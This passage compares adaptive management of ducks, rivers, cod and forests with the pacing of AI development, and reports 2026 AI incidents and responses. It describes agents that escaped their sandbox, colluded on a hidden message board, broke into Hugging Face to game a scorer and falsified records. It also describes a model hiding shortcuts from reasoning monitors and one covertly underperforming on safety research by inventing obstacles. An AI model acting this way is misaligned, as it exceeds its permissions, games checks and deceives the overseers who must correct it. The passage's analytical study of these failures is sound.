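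- Managers could reverse their choices. Hunters take about 11% of adult male mallards in a liberal season, and if that proves too many, the Service can shorten a later season while the population recovers. Nobody could correct an AI takeover this way.
- One agency had the authority to act. The Service sets the limits within which each state chooses its season. Black ducks have been harder to manage because the United States and Canada share them. A formula for dividing the harvest fairly would have forced cuts on American hunters even when Canada had a liberal season, so the two countries suspended part of it and began to renegotiate.
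- The parties agreed on an aim, which was to keep the harvest as large as possible over the long run. This also protected the ducks, since future harvests depend on a healthy population. People could accept the yearly choice without agreeing about the biology.
- The surveys already existed. Governments had been counting ducks across much of the continent since 1955, and had designed the surveys to inform hunting rules. When the pandemic stopped the main count in 2020 and 2021, the Service could still set seasons from its models' predictions, but it could not update their weights.

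## Why does learning while acting so often fail in fisheries, rivers and forests?

Unlike the duck programme, most attempts at adaptive management have never got as far as an experiment. In *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems*, Walters (1997), one of the method's inventors, reviewed 25 planning exercises he had joined over 20 years. Seven led to fairly large experiments, only two of which had adequate controls and enough repetition. In two other exercises, the planners couldn't devise a practical experiment. The remaining sixteen either vanished or got stuck in endless modelling.

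Walters (2007), in *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?*, extended the count to roughly 100 or more attempts at adaptive management, on problems ranging from endangered desert fish to the Great Barrier Reef. Most failed in the sense that nobody ever ran an experimental programme. The few that did run one had serious trouble with monitoring. The count is too approximate to calculate a success rate.

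Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013), in *Adaptive management of biological systems*, chose their cases more systematically. In October 2011 they searched a large database for English-language articles on adaptive management in ecology, fisheries, forestry and conservation, then filtered the results with stricter and stricter tests.

| What passed the test | Number |
|---|---|
| Articles on the subject | 1,336 |
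| Articles that strongly emphasise it | 316 |
| Articles that claim to describe a real project | 61 |
| Separate projects in those articles | 54 |
| Projects with quantitative results | 27 |
| Projects that compare results with a model of the system | 13 |

(The review's abstract describes the 13 more loosely, as projects with published monitoring data.)

Thirteen out of 54 is 24%, close to the 28% of Walters's exercises that led to a large experiment, but the agreement is probably a coincidence. Projects abandoned early seldom reach a journal, so counting articles makes the method look more successful than it is. The count also misses work that appears only in agency reports, which may be why Westgate and colleagues found no fisheries projects. Walters's 25 cases include projects abandoned early, but they all come from one man's experience.

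In both counts, a project succeeded if people actually used the method, whether or not the fish or the forests ended up better off. Westgate and colleagues' 13 projects include the duck programme, but also Glen Canyon Dam and the Northwest Forest Plan, which many people regard as disappointments. Gregory, Ohlson and Arvai found in *Deconstructing Adaptive Management* that many initiatives promoted as adaptive management seemed to lack its essential features.

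### Glen Canyon Dam: sand

Glen Canyon Dam is on the Colorado River in Arizona, just upstream of the Grand Canyon. Since 1963 it has trapped the sand that yearly floods used to spread along the banks. By 1974, according to the US Geological Survey, scientists had found that the sandbars downstream were eroding. Fish shelter behind these sandbars and rafters camp on them.

In 1995 the government's planners expected that if the dam's releases varied less from hour to hour, sand from tributaries would build up on the riverbed for years. An occasional artificial flood would then lift the sand onto the banks. The Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the dam, released the first such flood in 1996. Monitoring then showed that the river quickly carried new sand away instead of storing it. Scientists worked out that a flood builds sandbars well only if it comes soon after a tributary has delivered fresh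 sand, and floods in 2004 and 2008 supported this.

In 2012, the Interior Department adopted a protocol that allows one or two floods a year after the Paria River, a tributary below the dam, brings in enough sand. Melis, Walters and Korman (2015), in *Surprise and Opportunity for Learning in Grand Canyon*, point out that scientists learned fairly fast after 1996, but that changing the dam's operations took more than a decade.

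There were good reasons for some of that delay. Water that bypasses the turbines generates no electricity, the new sandbars soon erode, and a flood can build beaches upstream by washing sand away from beaches further down. People needed time to decide whether the floods were worth it. *Making the Connection from Monitoring and Evaluation to Adjustment*, by Kubly and Knowles of the Bureau, adds that findings are very difficult to turn into decisions when they clash with what participants value, or when a change burdens some participants much more than others.

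Even a rule doesn't guarantee a flood. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Glen Canyon Dam* page lists floods in five of the first seven autumns under the protocol, then none until April 2023. In autumn 2025 there was enough sand for a flood, but according to a Bureau of Reclamation (2025) meeting summary, operational constraints and a government shutdown prevented one. Walton (2026) reported in *At Glen Canyon Dam, Trump Administration Privileges Hydropower over Ecosystems* that the administration had decided against releases even though conditions met the scientific thresholds for them. Sand high on the banks is declining, partly because floods are so rare.

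### Glen Canyon Dam: fish

The floods' effects on fish have been harder to understand than their effects on sand. Rainbow trout, which people introduced for anglers, may compete with and eat young humpback chub, a protected native fish. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Glen Canyon Dam High-Flow Experiments Provide Insights for Future Flow Management* (2011) explained that the floods built sandbars but might also greatly increase the number of trout, as the spring 2008 flood unexpectedly had. A policy that restored sandbars could therefore harm the chub.

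Chub numbers rose in the 2000s, and nobody could say exactly why. Drought had lowered Lake Powell, the reservoir behind the dam, so warmer water was reaching the canyon. Crews had also removed trout and other introduced fish near the chub's main nursery between 2003 and 2006, although trout had begun to decline before the crews started. Melis and colleagues set out the combinations that people had observed:

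| | Few trout | Many trout |
|---|---|---|
| Colder water | Chub did poorly (1991–93) | Chub did poorly (1994–99) |
| Warmer water | Chub did better (2003–09) | Unknown |

Filling the empty box, a warm river with the trout left alone, would show whether warm water is enough by itself. Managers could wait for the weather to fill it, which might never happen, or warm the river on purpose. Melis and colleagues preferred deliberate warming for learning, unless its costs or risks were unacceptable. They also advised managers to see two or three results from each policy before giving up on it. With four policies and one test a year, that takes eight to twelve years.

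Only about half of the 1995 predictions that scientists later checked were correct. Some errors came from factors that nobody had put in the models, which ecological modellers call "vampires in the basement". One was an invasive snail that gives trout little nourishment.

The programme's quickest response was to smallmouth bass, a predator that threatens the chub. Biologists found young bass below the dam in 2022, and two years later, in July 2024, the government approved releases of cold water from deep in the lake to stop them from spawning. An AI-generated meeting summary from the Bureau of Reclamation (2026), which may contain errors, reports evidence that the releases reduced the number of young bass. Replacing the electricity lost to the releases cost $19 million in 2024 and $6.5 million in 2025. After two summers, the Bureau cancelled the releases for 2026 because of concerns about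 hydropower, according to KUER's *Feds say no Lake Powell cool water releases this year* (2026).

### Northern cod

Canada's northern cod live off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland. The catch reached a record of about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, most of it taken by foreign trawlers, and the stock shrank. Canada took control of the waters out to 200 nautical miles in 1977 and set quotas meant to limit the catch to about a fifth of the fishable stock each year. The stock seemed to recover, and by 1984 the quota had reached 266,000 tonnes.

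Government scientists had two main measures of how many cod there were. Research ships trawled at randomly chosen places each autumn, which gave a fair but noisy estimate; the 1986 survey, for example, was far too high. Commercial trawlers reported how much they caught per hour. That figure stayed high because crews were getting better at finding cod and the remaining cod bunched together.

Suppose the catch per hour is proportional to the square root of the number of fish. If three quarters of the fish disappear, the catch per hour only halves. If crews also become twice as good at finding fish, it doesn't change. Walters warned in 1997 that catch rates tend to overestimate both the size of a stock and its productivity, and that detailed data on the ages of the fish don't correct this. In Newfoundland, scientists used both catch rates and a survey, so the misleading catch rates hid part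 of what the survey was showing.

Overestimating the stock leads to overfishing. A quota of 266,000 tonnes would take a fifth of an estimated stock of 1.33 million tonnes, but two fifths if the true stock is half that size.

Inshore fishers, who catch cod when it swims to the coast, were the first to notice the decline. During the 1980s they reported fewer and smaller fish, and in 1986 their association published a review arguing that the government was overestimating the stock. Officials tended to blame cold water for the poor inshore catches. Early in 1989 the government's scientists reworked their figures and concluded that boats had been taking about twice the intended share of the stock for years. An independent panel broadly agreed in 1990.

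The original target would have required a quota of about 125,000 tonnes for 1989, but the minister, worried about jobs in coastal towns, set it at 235,000. The quota was still 185,000 tonnes at the start of 1992. After another bad survey the government cut it to 120,000 in February, and on 2 July it closed the fishery, putting about 30,000 people out of work.

A simple calculation shows why those three years mattered so much. Suppose a stock of 700,000 tonnes would grow by 20% a year if nobody fished it, and boats take 240,000 tonnes every year. (The numbers are invented, but not far from the quotas of the time.)

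| Year | Stock at the start (tonnes) | Share caught | Fall during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700,000 | 34% | 14% |
| 2 | 600,000 | 40% | 20% |
| 3 | 480,000 | 50% | 30% |
| 4 | 336,000 | 71% | 51% |

By the end of year 5 there are no fish left. The fall in year 1 is too small to distinguish from survey noise, and the first obvious fall comes in year 4. Cutting the catch to 125,000 tonnes at the start of year 2 would hold the stock almost steady, but if the same cut came at the start of year 4, the stock would still shrink, at first by 17% a year and then faster.

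The government planned to close the fishery for two years. The stock kept falling, and by the mid-1990s it was a tiny fraction of its size in the 1980s. Cold water and a shortage of capelin, the small fish that cod eat, probably contributed, though scientists still argue about how much. A small inshore fishery reopened in 1999 and closed again in 2003. Canada lifted the moratorium only in June 2024, with a quota of 18,000 tonnes, about 7% of the quota forty years earlier. A government can easily lift a closure, but the damage that led to this one took more than thirty years to undo even in part.

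### The Northwest Forest Plan

The US government adopted the Northwest Forest Plan in 1994 to end a long fight over logging in the old forests of Washington, Oregon and northern California, where the threatened northern spotted owl lives. The plan set aside about 1.5 million acres as ten "adaptive management areas", where foresters were supposed to test new ways of combining logging with wildlife protection.

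They ran few experiments there. Most of the plan's protective rules also applied inside the areas, so before cutting trees, staff often had to survey for obscure snails, lichens and fungi. Regulators wanted assurance that a trial wouldn't harm protected species, which is hard to give before running the trial. Funding for the areas had mostly ended by the end of the 1990s, and few managers wanted to risk a lawsuit for the sake of learning. There were exceptions, such as in Oregon's Blue River watershed, where foresters tried a pattern of cutting based on past wildfires.

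The plan was better at monitoring. Its owl counts showed that barred owls, larger relatives from the east, were displacing spotted owls even where nobody was logging. By 2004 a government review counted them as a serious threat. Testing this meant shooting barred owls in some places and not in others, which required permits, environmental reviews and a willingness to kill one protected bird to help another. The results, published in 2021, showed that spotted owls declined by 0.2% a year where crews had removed barred owls and by 12.1% a year where they had not. The government approved a wider removal programme in August 2024.

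A population declining by 12.1% a year halves in about five and a half years. The experiment was clear and well designed, but it had little to do with the areas the plan had reserved for experiments.

### How long the lessons took

| Problem | First signal | Agreed interpretation | Changed action | Signal to action | Speed of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbars | 1974 | About 2002 | 2012 | 38 years | Decades |
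| Smallmouth bass | 2022 | About 2023 | 2024 | 2 years | A few breeding seasons |
| Northern cod | 1986 | 1989–90 | 1992 | 6 years | Most of the stock in about five years |
| Spotted owls | 2004 | 2021 | 2024 | 20 years | Half in five and a half years |

The dates involve some judgement. Counting from the 1996 flood, for example, would cut the 38 years for sandbars to 16. But the pattern doesn't depend on the exact years. The cod managers reacted much faster than the sandbar managers but did far more damage by being late, because their problem worsened faster than they reacted.

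Better science would have shortened only part of these delays. After people broadly agreed on what was happening, it took about ten more years to change the rules for sandbars, and about three more each for cod and owls.

### Was the method at fault?

Defenders of adaptive management reply that most of these programmes never really tried it. Walters attributed the failures in his 2007 count to too little money for monitoring, decision-makers who wouldn't admit uncertainty, and a shortage of people willing to do the hard work of leading a new programme. He later commented in *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes* that active policy tests with stakeholders had done very well. In California, by contrast, there was little commitment to monitoring whether marine reserves worked, even though the law required an adaptive approach to them.

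This reply is right about most of the cases in the counts, because an experiment that nobody ran can't show that experiments don't work. Westgate and colleagues also see no clearly better alternative. In their view, trial and error looks more successful only because it hides how little people know.

Adaptive management needs will and money, and their absence is predictable. Johnson and Pine, in *Governing for Learning*, argue that managers have good reasons to avoid the method. It requires them to state in advance what they don't know and gives critics a record of their mistakes, while the benefits may arrive long after the managers have left. At a discount rate of 3%, a dollar of benefit twenty years away is worth 55 cents today. Johnson and Pine say a typical result is a programme with years of data and no learning, because nobody wrote down what would change if the results were surprising.

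Northern cod is also a difficult case for defenders of learning while acting. Canada never ran the fishery as an experiment, but it had most of the advantages of the duck programme, including yearly surveys, yearly decisions, a clear target and one government with the power to set the quota. Money for monitoring wasn't the main problem. Political will was certainly lacking in 1989, when the minister was warned but still set the quota at nearly twice the advised level. By then, though, managers had already lost several years to misleading data. The duck managers had more room for error, because hunters take a much smaller share of the mallards each year than the fishery took of the cod.

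Johnson and Pine would use learning while acting only where managers make the same kind of decision repeatedly, have a good deal of control, and face uncertainty that study can reduce. They would use something else for a one-off decision. Yearly limits on compute for AI research would fit these conditions fairly well, but releasing a system that might permanently take control would not.

### Which causes would apply to AI?

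Noise from natural changes would be less of a problem with AI. In *Surprise and Opportunity in Adaptive Management of the Grand Canyon Aquatic Ecosystem*, Walters blames the programme's ambiguous results on inadequate monitoring and on natural changes during the experiments. Researchers had no second Grand Canyon for comparison, but a company can make a thousand copies of a model, change one thing and compare them the same day.

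However, measures of AI could mislead in the same way as the trawlers' catch rates, which came from people whose job was to catch fish and stayed good until very late. Sales and customer satisfaction could look just as healthy while a model was becoming dangerous. A model may also behave better when it can tell that people are testing it, a problem that people counting cod don't have.

The fear of risky experiments would apply more strongly to AI. Walters thought that most such objections in river and coastal management were excuses for delay, and that people forgot to count the risks of carrying on as before. On the Hudson River, an experiment with the timing of power plant shutdowns would have cost several million dollars a year, while environmental groups were demanding cooling towers that could cost $1 billion. Even a 10% chance of having to build the towers meant an expected cost of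 $100 million. But Walters accepted that some experiments are too dangerous, such as the decisive test for Pacific halibut, which would have been to keep fishing hard while the stock was falling. Deploying a possibly uncontrollable AI to see what happens seems closer to the halibut test than to the Hudson experiment.

Small trials are the natural compromise, but they can miss large-scale effects. On the Fraser River in Canada, Walters and a colleague wanted to cut fishing across the whole river to see whether salmon would return to empty spawning grounds. Government biologists offered to test one or a few sites instead. That would have missed the main effect, because salmon may spread to new sites only when the whole population is large. A small trial of AI would also miss dangers that appear only when many systems interact or when people depend on them.

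AI would certainly also have groups that gain from delay. In the river cases, these included power companies, fishing fleets and scientists. Seven of Walters's 25 exercises turned into long programmes of data collection and modelling, and he accused researchers and managers of "deplorable self-interest" in protecting their existing work. AI companies have much more money at stake than the operator of a hydroelectric dam. Safety researchers could be tempted to ask for one more study when the evidence already justified a decision.

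A lack of authority would probably be a worse problem for AI than it has been at Glen Canyon. *Collaborative Planning and Adaptive Management in Glen Canyon* attributes much of that programme's failure to its original design by Congress and the Interior Department. The programme's committee of interested parties can only advise, but the department above it can order a controlled flood. No single body has similar authority over AI companies in rival countries.

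The speed of harm matters only relative to the speed of feedback. Tests on AI systems take days or weeks, while a chub population may need a decade to show the effect of a new policy, so an 18-month takeoff could allow more rounds of evidence than the cod managers had between 1989 and 1992. But in those fisheries and rivers, the slow steps came after the evidence arrived, when people had to agree on what it meant and then give something up. Faster technology doesn't by itself speed up those steps. Even the fastest response in the table, to the smallmouth bass, took two years, which is longer than the 18-month takeoff.

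## How fast did AI companies and governments react to the warnings of 2026?

The responses to the AI incidents of 2026 came in much less than two years, but by early December few had changed companies' obligations. The clearest warning came in July, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents in these tests were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Without being told to, they got around both restrictions and broke into OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face.

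Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to cooperate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. Most seem to have joined to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. Some gave up their own chance of passing to collect information for the others. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and took part anyway.

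### Sixty-eight days inside OpenAI

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, during training. In late May an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July other staff responded to an outage the agents had caused, but the leaders of that response didn't know about the message board. The repairs happened to erase it, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had built a new one, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face.

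OpenAI began to investigate only on 19 July, after a security alert. That was 68 days after the first message, about seven weeks after staff first noticed something wrong, and eight days after the break-in. Hugging Face had already announced the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible.

Better evidence would not have shortened this delay much, because people inside the company had already seen the evidence but were not the ones deciding whether to continue the tests. OpenAI used monitors to read its models' reasoning in many training runs, but had not switched them on for these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

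Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it acted quickly. It locked away the model mainly responsible, paused reinforcement learning on the models it planned to release, and moved staff to security and alignment. On 26 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Staff now have 30 minutes to show that a alert of the most serious kind is false. If they can't, they are expected to stop the activity.

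METR and Redwood did not check whether these repairs work. Their agreement with OpenAI left out its safeguards and its plans for fixing them, and allowed the company to remove non-public information from their report. (They took no payment, and said that OpenAI had removed nothing important without their noting it.)

### From disclosure to deadlines

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July. The table counts the days from then and gives the position in early December.

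| Date | Days | Response | Legal force | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | 7 | Employees' letter on pacing | None, a request | Published |
| 26 August | 36 | METR and Redwood's report | Voluntary | Published |
| 12 September | 53 | Amodei's call for pacing | Outside evaluators voluntary, the rest proposed | Evaluators at work in Anthropic |
| 29 September | 70 | White House Accord | Voluntary | Signed |
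| 16 November | 118 | California's lawsuit against OpenAI | Binding only if the state wins or OpenAI settles | Filed |
| 30 November | 132 | Amodei's principles for a law | Proposed | No more than an outline |
| 30 November | 132 | Anthropic's 14-day wait and training delay | Voluntary | Wait announced, delay under way |
| 31 December | 163 | Deadline for hiring outside auditors | Voluntary | Not yet due |
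| 31 January 2027 | 194 | Deadline for minimum internal controls | Voluntary | Not yet due |

In the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. Seven days is a short time to collect so many signatures, so some of the work may well have begun before OpenAI's disclosure.

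Amodei's September plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step at once, and Amodei wrote in November that the evaluators had started work.

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. (The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control they promised:

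1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks that those controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator who checks the controls independently.
4. A committee of independent board members who receive reports from all of these people.

These layers fit the July failure fairly well, since a team whose job was to check the monitoring might have noticed that nobody had switched it on for the tests. But the accord created no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding".

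It also had no dates. The companies agreed to deadlines at a meeting with the government's AI task force in early December, about 65 days after they signed. Under the terms listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have held a first board committee meeting on compliance. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

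Trump had announced the task force on 4 October, day 75 (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its first action followed a different incident, in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). By mid-October the task force had told companies to report such incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

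California's lawsuit is the only response in the table that could force a company to act. The Los Angeles Times reported in November that the state accuses OpenAI of endangering the public and says the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A court could take years to rule on these claims.

### Is that fast enough?

In his September essay, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm as badly aligned as July's but more capable could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought it might do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that the potential damage would keep growing after that. In the table's count, six months after the essay is day 234 (12 March 2027) and twelve months after is day 418.

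The last deadline in the table falls on day 194, 40 days before the early end of that range and more than seven months before the late end, so the companies would be in time, though perhaps not by much. An auditor hired on 31 December would have 71 days before 12 March to check whether a company's controls worked and get the company to fix them. A law would be less likely to be ready in time, since Congress would have only 102 days from Amodei's outline to write one, pass it and bring it into force.

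Models also improve more during the wait than the number of days suggests. METR reported in November that Anthropic was advancing at about twice its 2024–25 pace. If the rest of the industry is doing the same, the 194 days contain about thirteen months of progress at the old pace, or between eight and nineteen months across METR's range of estimates. The controls that companies introduce in January therefore have to work on much stronger models than those that attacked Hugging Face.

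Amodei's range is one person's worry, and he did not say how he arrived at it. But Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, gives a similar figure in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She thinks that by about the end of February agents will probably be able to set up a "rogue deployment", running inside an AI company without its knowledge. She sees this as a first step that could lead to a takeover, because such agents could tamper with the company's security and with later models. People could probably still recover from a botnet, though after great harm, but they might not recover from a rogue deployment that nobody found.

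### The wait between models

Amodei's November outline would require companies to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and to disclose serious incidents. The government or licensed outsiders would test models, and evaluators would work inside every frontier company. The government could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

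The most unusual part is the speed limit, which would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. In the meantime, the company could study the new model and continue capability research with its older ones. The aim is to interrupt the loop in which each model speeds up work on the next, and to give people time to look for problems before a model can influence its successors.

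How much the wait slows a company depends on how often new models arrive. The table shows what share of a model's time as the company's newest is available for helping to build the next one.

| Length of wait | A new model every 180 days | A new model every 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 92% | 84% |
| 60 days | 67% | 33% |
| 90 days | 50% | 0% |

A fixed wait therefore becomes stricter as progress speeds up, which is a useful property in a rule for takeoff. At 90 days in the right-hand column, the company would always be working with the model before its latest. But a company that improved its models in many small steps might never produce one that counted as much stronger. (Lifland's estimate of the wait's effect assumes away this loophole.)

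Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland estimates that if the company kept the wait throughout takeoff, it would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei said that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting on the next generation, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Reuters report in The Straits Times, 2026).

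Anthropic also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Lifland's model suggests that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because a company can lose a good part of its lead over its rivals while hardly changing the date at which dangerous AI arrives.

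The delay gave the company time to prepare. Amodei said that Anthropic had moved staff to security and monitoring, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number means little unless we know how serious the issues were. He also said that no incident had caused the delay, so it was not a direct reaction to a warning. However, his September essay gave the Hugging Face attack as a reason for pacing in general.

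### How good were the warnings?

July's warning came late but was unusually clear. The agents planned in plain language on a message board that investigators could recover, and many wrote that what they were doing was wrong. They also tampered with their own records, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they studied. But the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer and took little care to hide from people. Cotra thinks they could easily have hidden their actions from people, and that there may not be another warning this clear before it is too late.

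It wasn't the first warning either. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had recently documented dozens of cases, across all the major AI companies, of agents clearly acting against their developers' or users' intentions. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. Every lag in the table would be longer if measured from those warnings.

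Findings from the autumn suggest that later warnings could be harder to see. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalised a model for shortcuts that appeared in its written reasoning. Afterwards the model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, which would have looked like a great improvement to someone reading its reasoning. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them had risen from 11.2% to 36.4%, and that reader would have missed these. Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

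In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as capabilities research, and about 10% when it described the same kind of work as safety research. The company's monitors mostly missed the underperformance.

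The gap was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Some of the tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks openly refusing many of these would arguably have been right. That makes the behaviour less sinister but no easier to detect. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

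A hidden shortfall of this size matters for the argument that safety research becomes more productive late in takeoff, because much of the extra productivity is supposed to come from AI's help. In Gan's scenario, a month of research at month 12 is worth as much as one at the start if productivity has risen by 27%. If models did all the work and did it 10/16 as well as people believed, productivity would be about 21% below its starting level instead. (This is an extreme case, since people still do some of the research and the gap appeared only on certain tasks.)

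Hidden behaviour also weakens the case for learning through deployment. In the earlier example of a dangerous technology, a live warning appeared in 70% of dangerous cases, and deploying in steps was better than studying first if the company acted on at least 34% of warnings. Google's penalty cut the share of visible shortcuts from 88.8% to 63.6%. The same proportional fall would reduce the 70% to about 50%, and the company would then have to act on at least 47% of warnings for deploying in steps to be better. If a warning appeared in only 30% of dangerous cases, it would have to act on at least 79%.

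Both companies found these problems themselves and published them, which is how learning during development is supposed to work. At OpenAI, staff noticed something odd that the automatic monitors had mostly missed. People may not be able to catch such things for much longer if agents produce far more work than anyone can read.

### Did the warnings work?

On an optimistic reading, AI companies and governments reacted quickly. Within eight weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, the head of one of the leading companies called for a slowdown, and Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed him. Tan's model, in which a warning shot does not slow a race by itself, would not predict that rivals would support a slowdown. OpenAI paused training at significant cost, and according to Basu, Altman said the company would postpone its stock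 market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The White House also took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

It is hard to know how much of this was due to the July attack. In the same few months, AI was also visibly speeding up AI research, which Amodei gave as his other reason for pacing. Also, a company that backs a slowdown everyone would have to join gives up very little until somebody imposes it.

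Critics say the warnings changed words more than behaviour. Olle Häggström, who had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, originally thought Amodei was proposing to slow to about 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, he revised this to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). The wait is between a sixth and a quarter as long as Amodei recommends for everyone. Häggström supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach dangerous levels, in which case the waits would add up to 84 days.

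In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) is more sympathetic but still calls Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate". He thinks a company that races to set a good example also makes its rivals race. Basu summed up the terms of the accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." On the day of the signing, OpenAI announced products that Basu says make AI more persistent and independent. A month earlier, the company had listed persistence on seemingly impossible tasks among the causes of the July attack.

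The critics' case is strong on rules, since none of the responses in the table had created a new legal duty by 6 December, 138 days after the disclosure. It is weaker on what happened inside the companies. OpenAI stopped training runs. Anthropic delayed one and, according to Reuters, paused the general release of new frontier models. Those decisions cost money, and companies that cared only about appearances could have done less. But each company chose its own measures and can end them at any time.

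Axios reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. The charge has some basis. Large companies can afford audits and licensed tests more easily than small ones, and a wait that applied to everyone would help today's leaders stay ahead. Anthropic had also just sold shares to the public, so it has investors to please.

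Other parts of the plan don't fit the charge well. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying a federal law should not protect a company from being sued. A company seeking protection from competitors and lawsuits would normally ask for the opposite. Sacks had welcomed the accord in September as a sign that the companies were "accepting responsibility". The accord and the November plan both call for outside checks on the companies' safety controls, but only the plan would make those checks compulsory.

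## What must be prepared in advance for a warning to be of use?

Some of the delays in 2026 came from work that people could have done before the warning. California and New York already had laws on advanced AI, but the Institute for Progress, a think tank, noted in an August 2026 report on the automation of AI research that neither state's laws would have required OpenAI to disclose the July attack. The companies promised internal safety teams and outside auditors only afterwards.

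People can use time to prepare to get better at reacting. To that extent, preparation time and reaction time are complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable, although people often treat them as rivals.

### Studying a danger and getting ready to act on it

In the earlier example, a company that deployed a possibly dangerous technology in steps, and acted on only 20% of live warnings, could expect 28.4. Suppose it first spends a year preparing, at a cost of a tenth of all value. Its researchers spot the danger 30% of the time when there is one. Its managers decide who can order a halt, train staff and rehearse, which raises the chance of acting on a live warning from 0.2 to 0.9. A warning appears in 70% of the dangerous cases that the researchers miss, so the company stops 63% of those cases and the other 37% end in disaster. The plan is worth

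0.9 × (80 − 60 × 0.7 × 0.37) = 58.0

which is about twice as much as going in steps without preparation. The gain depends heavily on how far the year raises the chance of acting.

| Chance of acting on a warning after the year | Researchers spot 30% of dangers | Researchers spot none |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (no change) | 39.5 | 25.6 |
| 30% | 42.1 | 29.3 |
| 50% | 47.4 | 36.9 |
| 70% | 52.7 | 44.5 |
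| 90% | 58.0 | 52.0 |

If preparation leaves the chance of acting at 20%, the gain over 28.4 shrinks from 29.6 to 11.1, and all of it comes from the researchers' findings. If they also find nothing, the year of delay results in a net loss of 2.8. But a small improvement in readiness, raising the chance of acting from 20% to 28%, is enough to offset the delay on its own.

Study partly substitutes for live warnings, because a company that reacts well would catch many of the same dangers later. The year's study is worth 11.1 to a company that acts on 20% of warnings, but only 0.2 to one that already acts on 90%. Readiness, by contrast, makes live warnings more valuable, though it adds nothing if none appear. Live warnings add 8.4 to the value of going in steps if the company acts on 20% of them, and 37.8 if it acts on 90%.

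If the year's delay also created an overhang, fewer warnings might come in time. In the bottom right of the table, the share of dangerous cases with a timely warning would have to fall from 70% to about 21% before the delay stopped being worthwhile.

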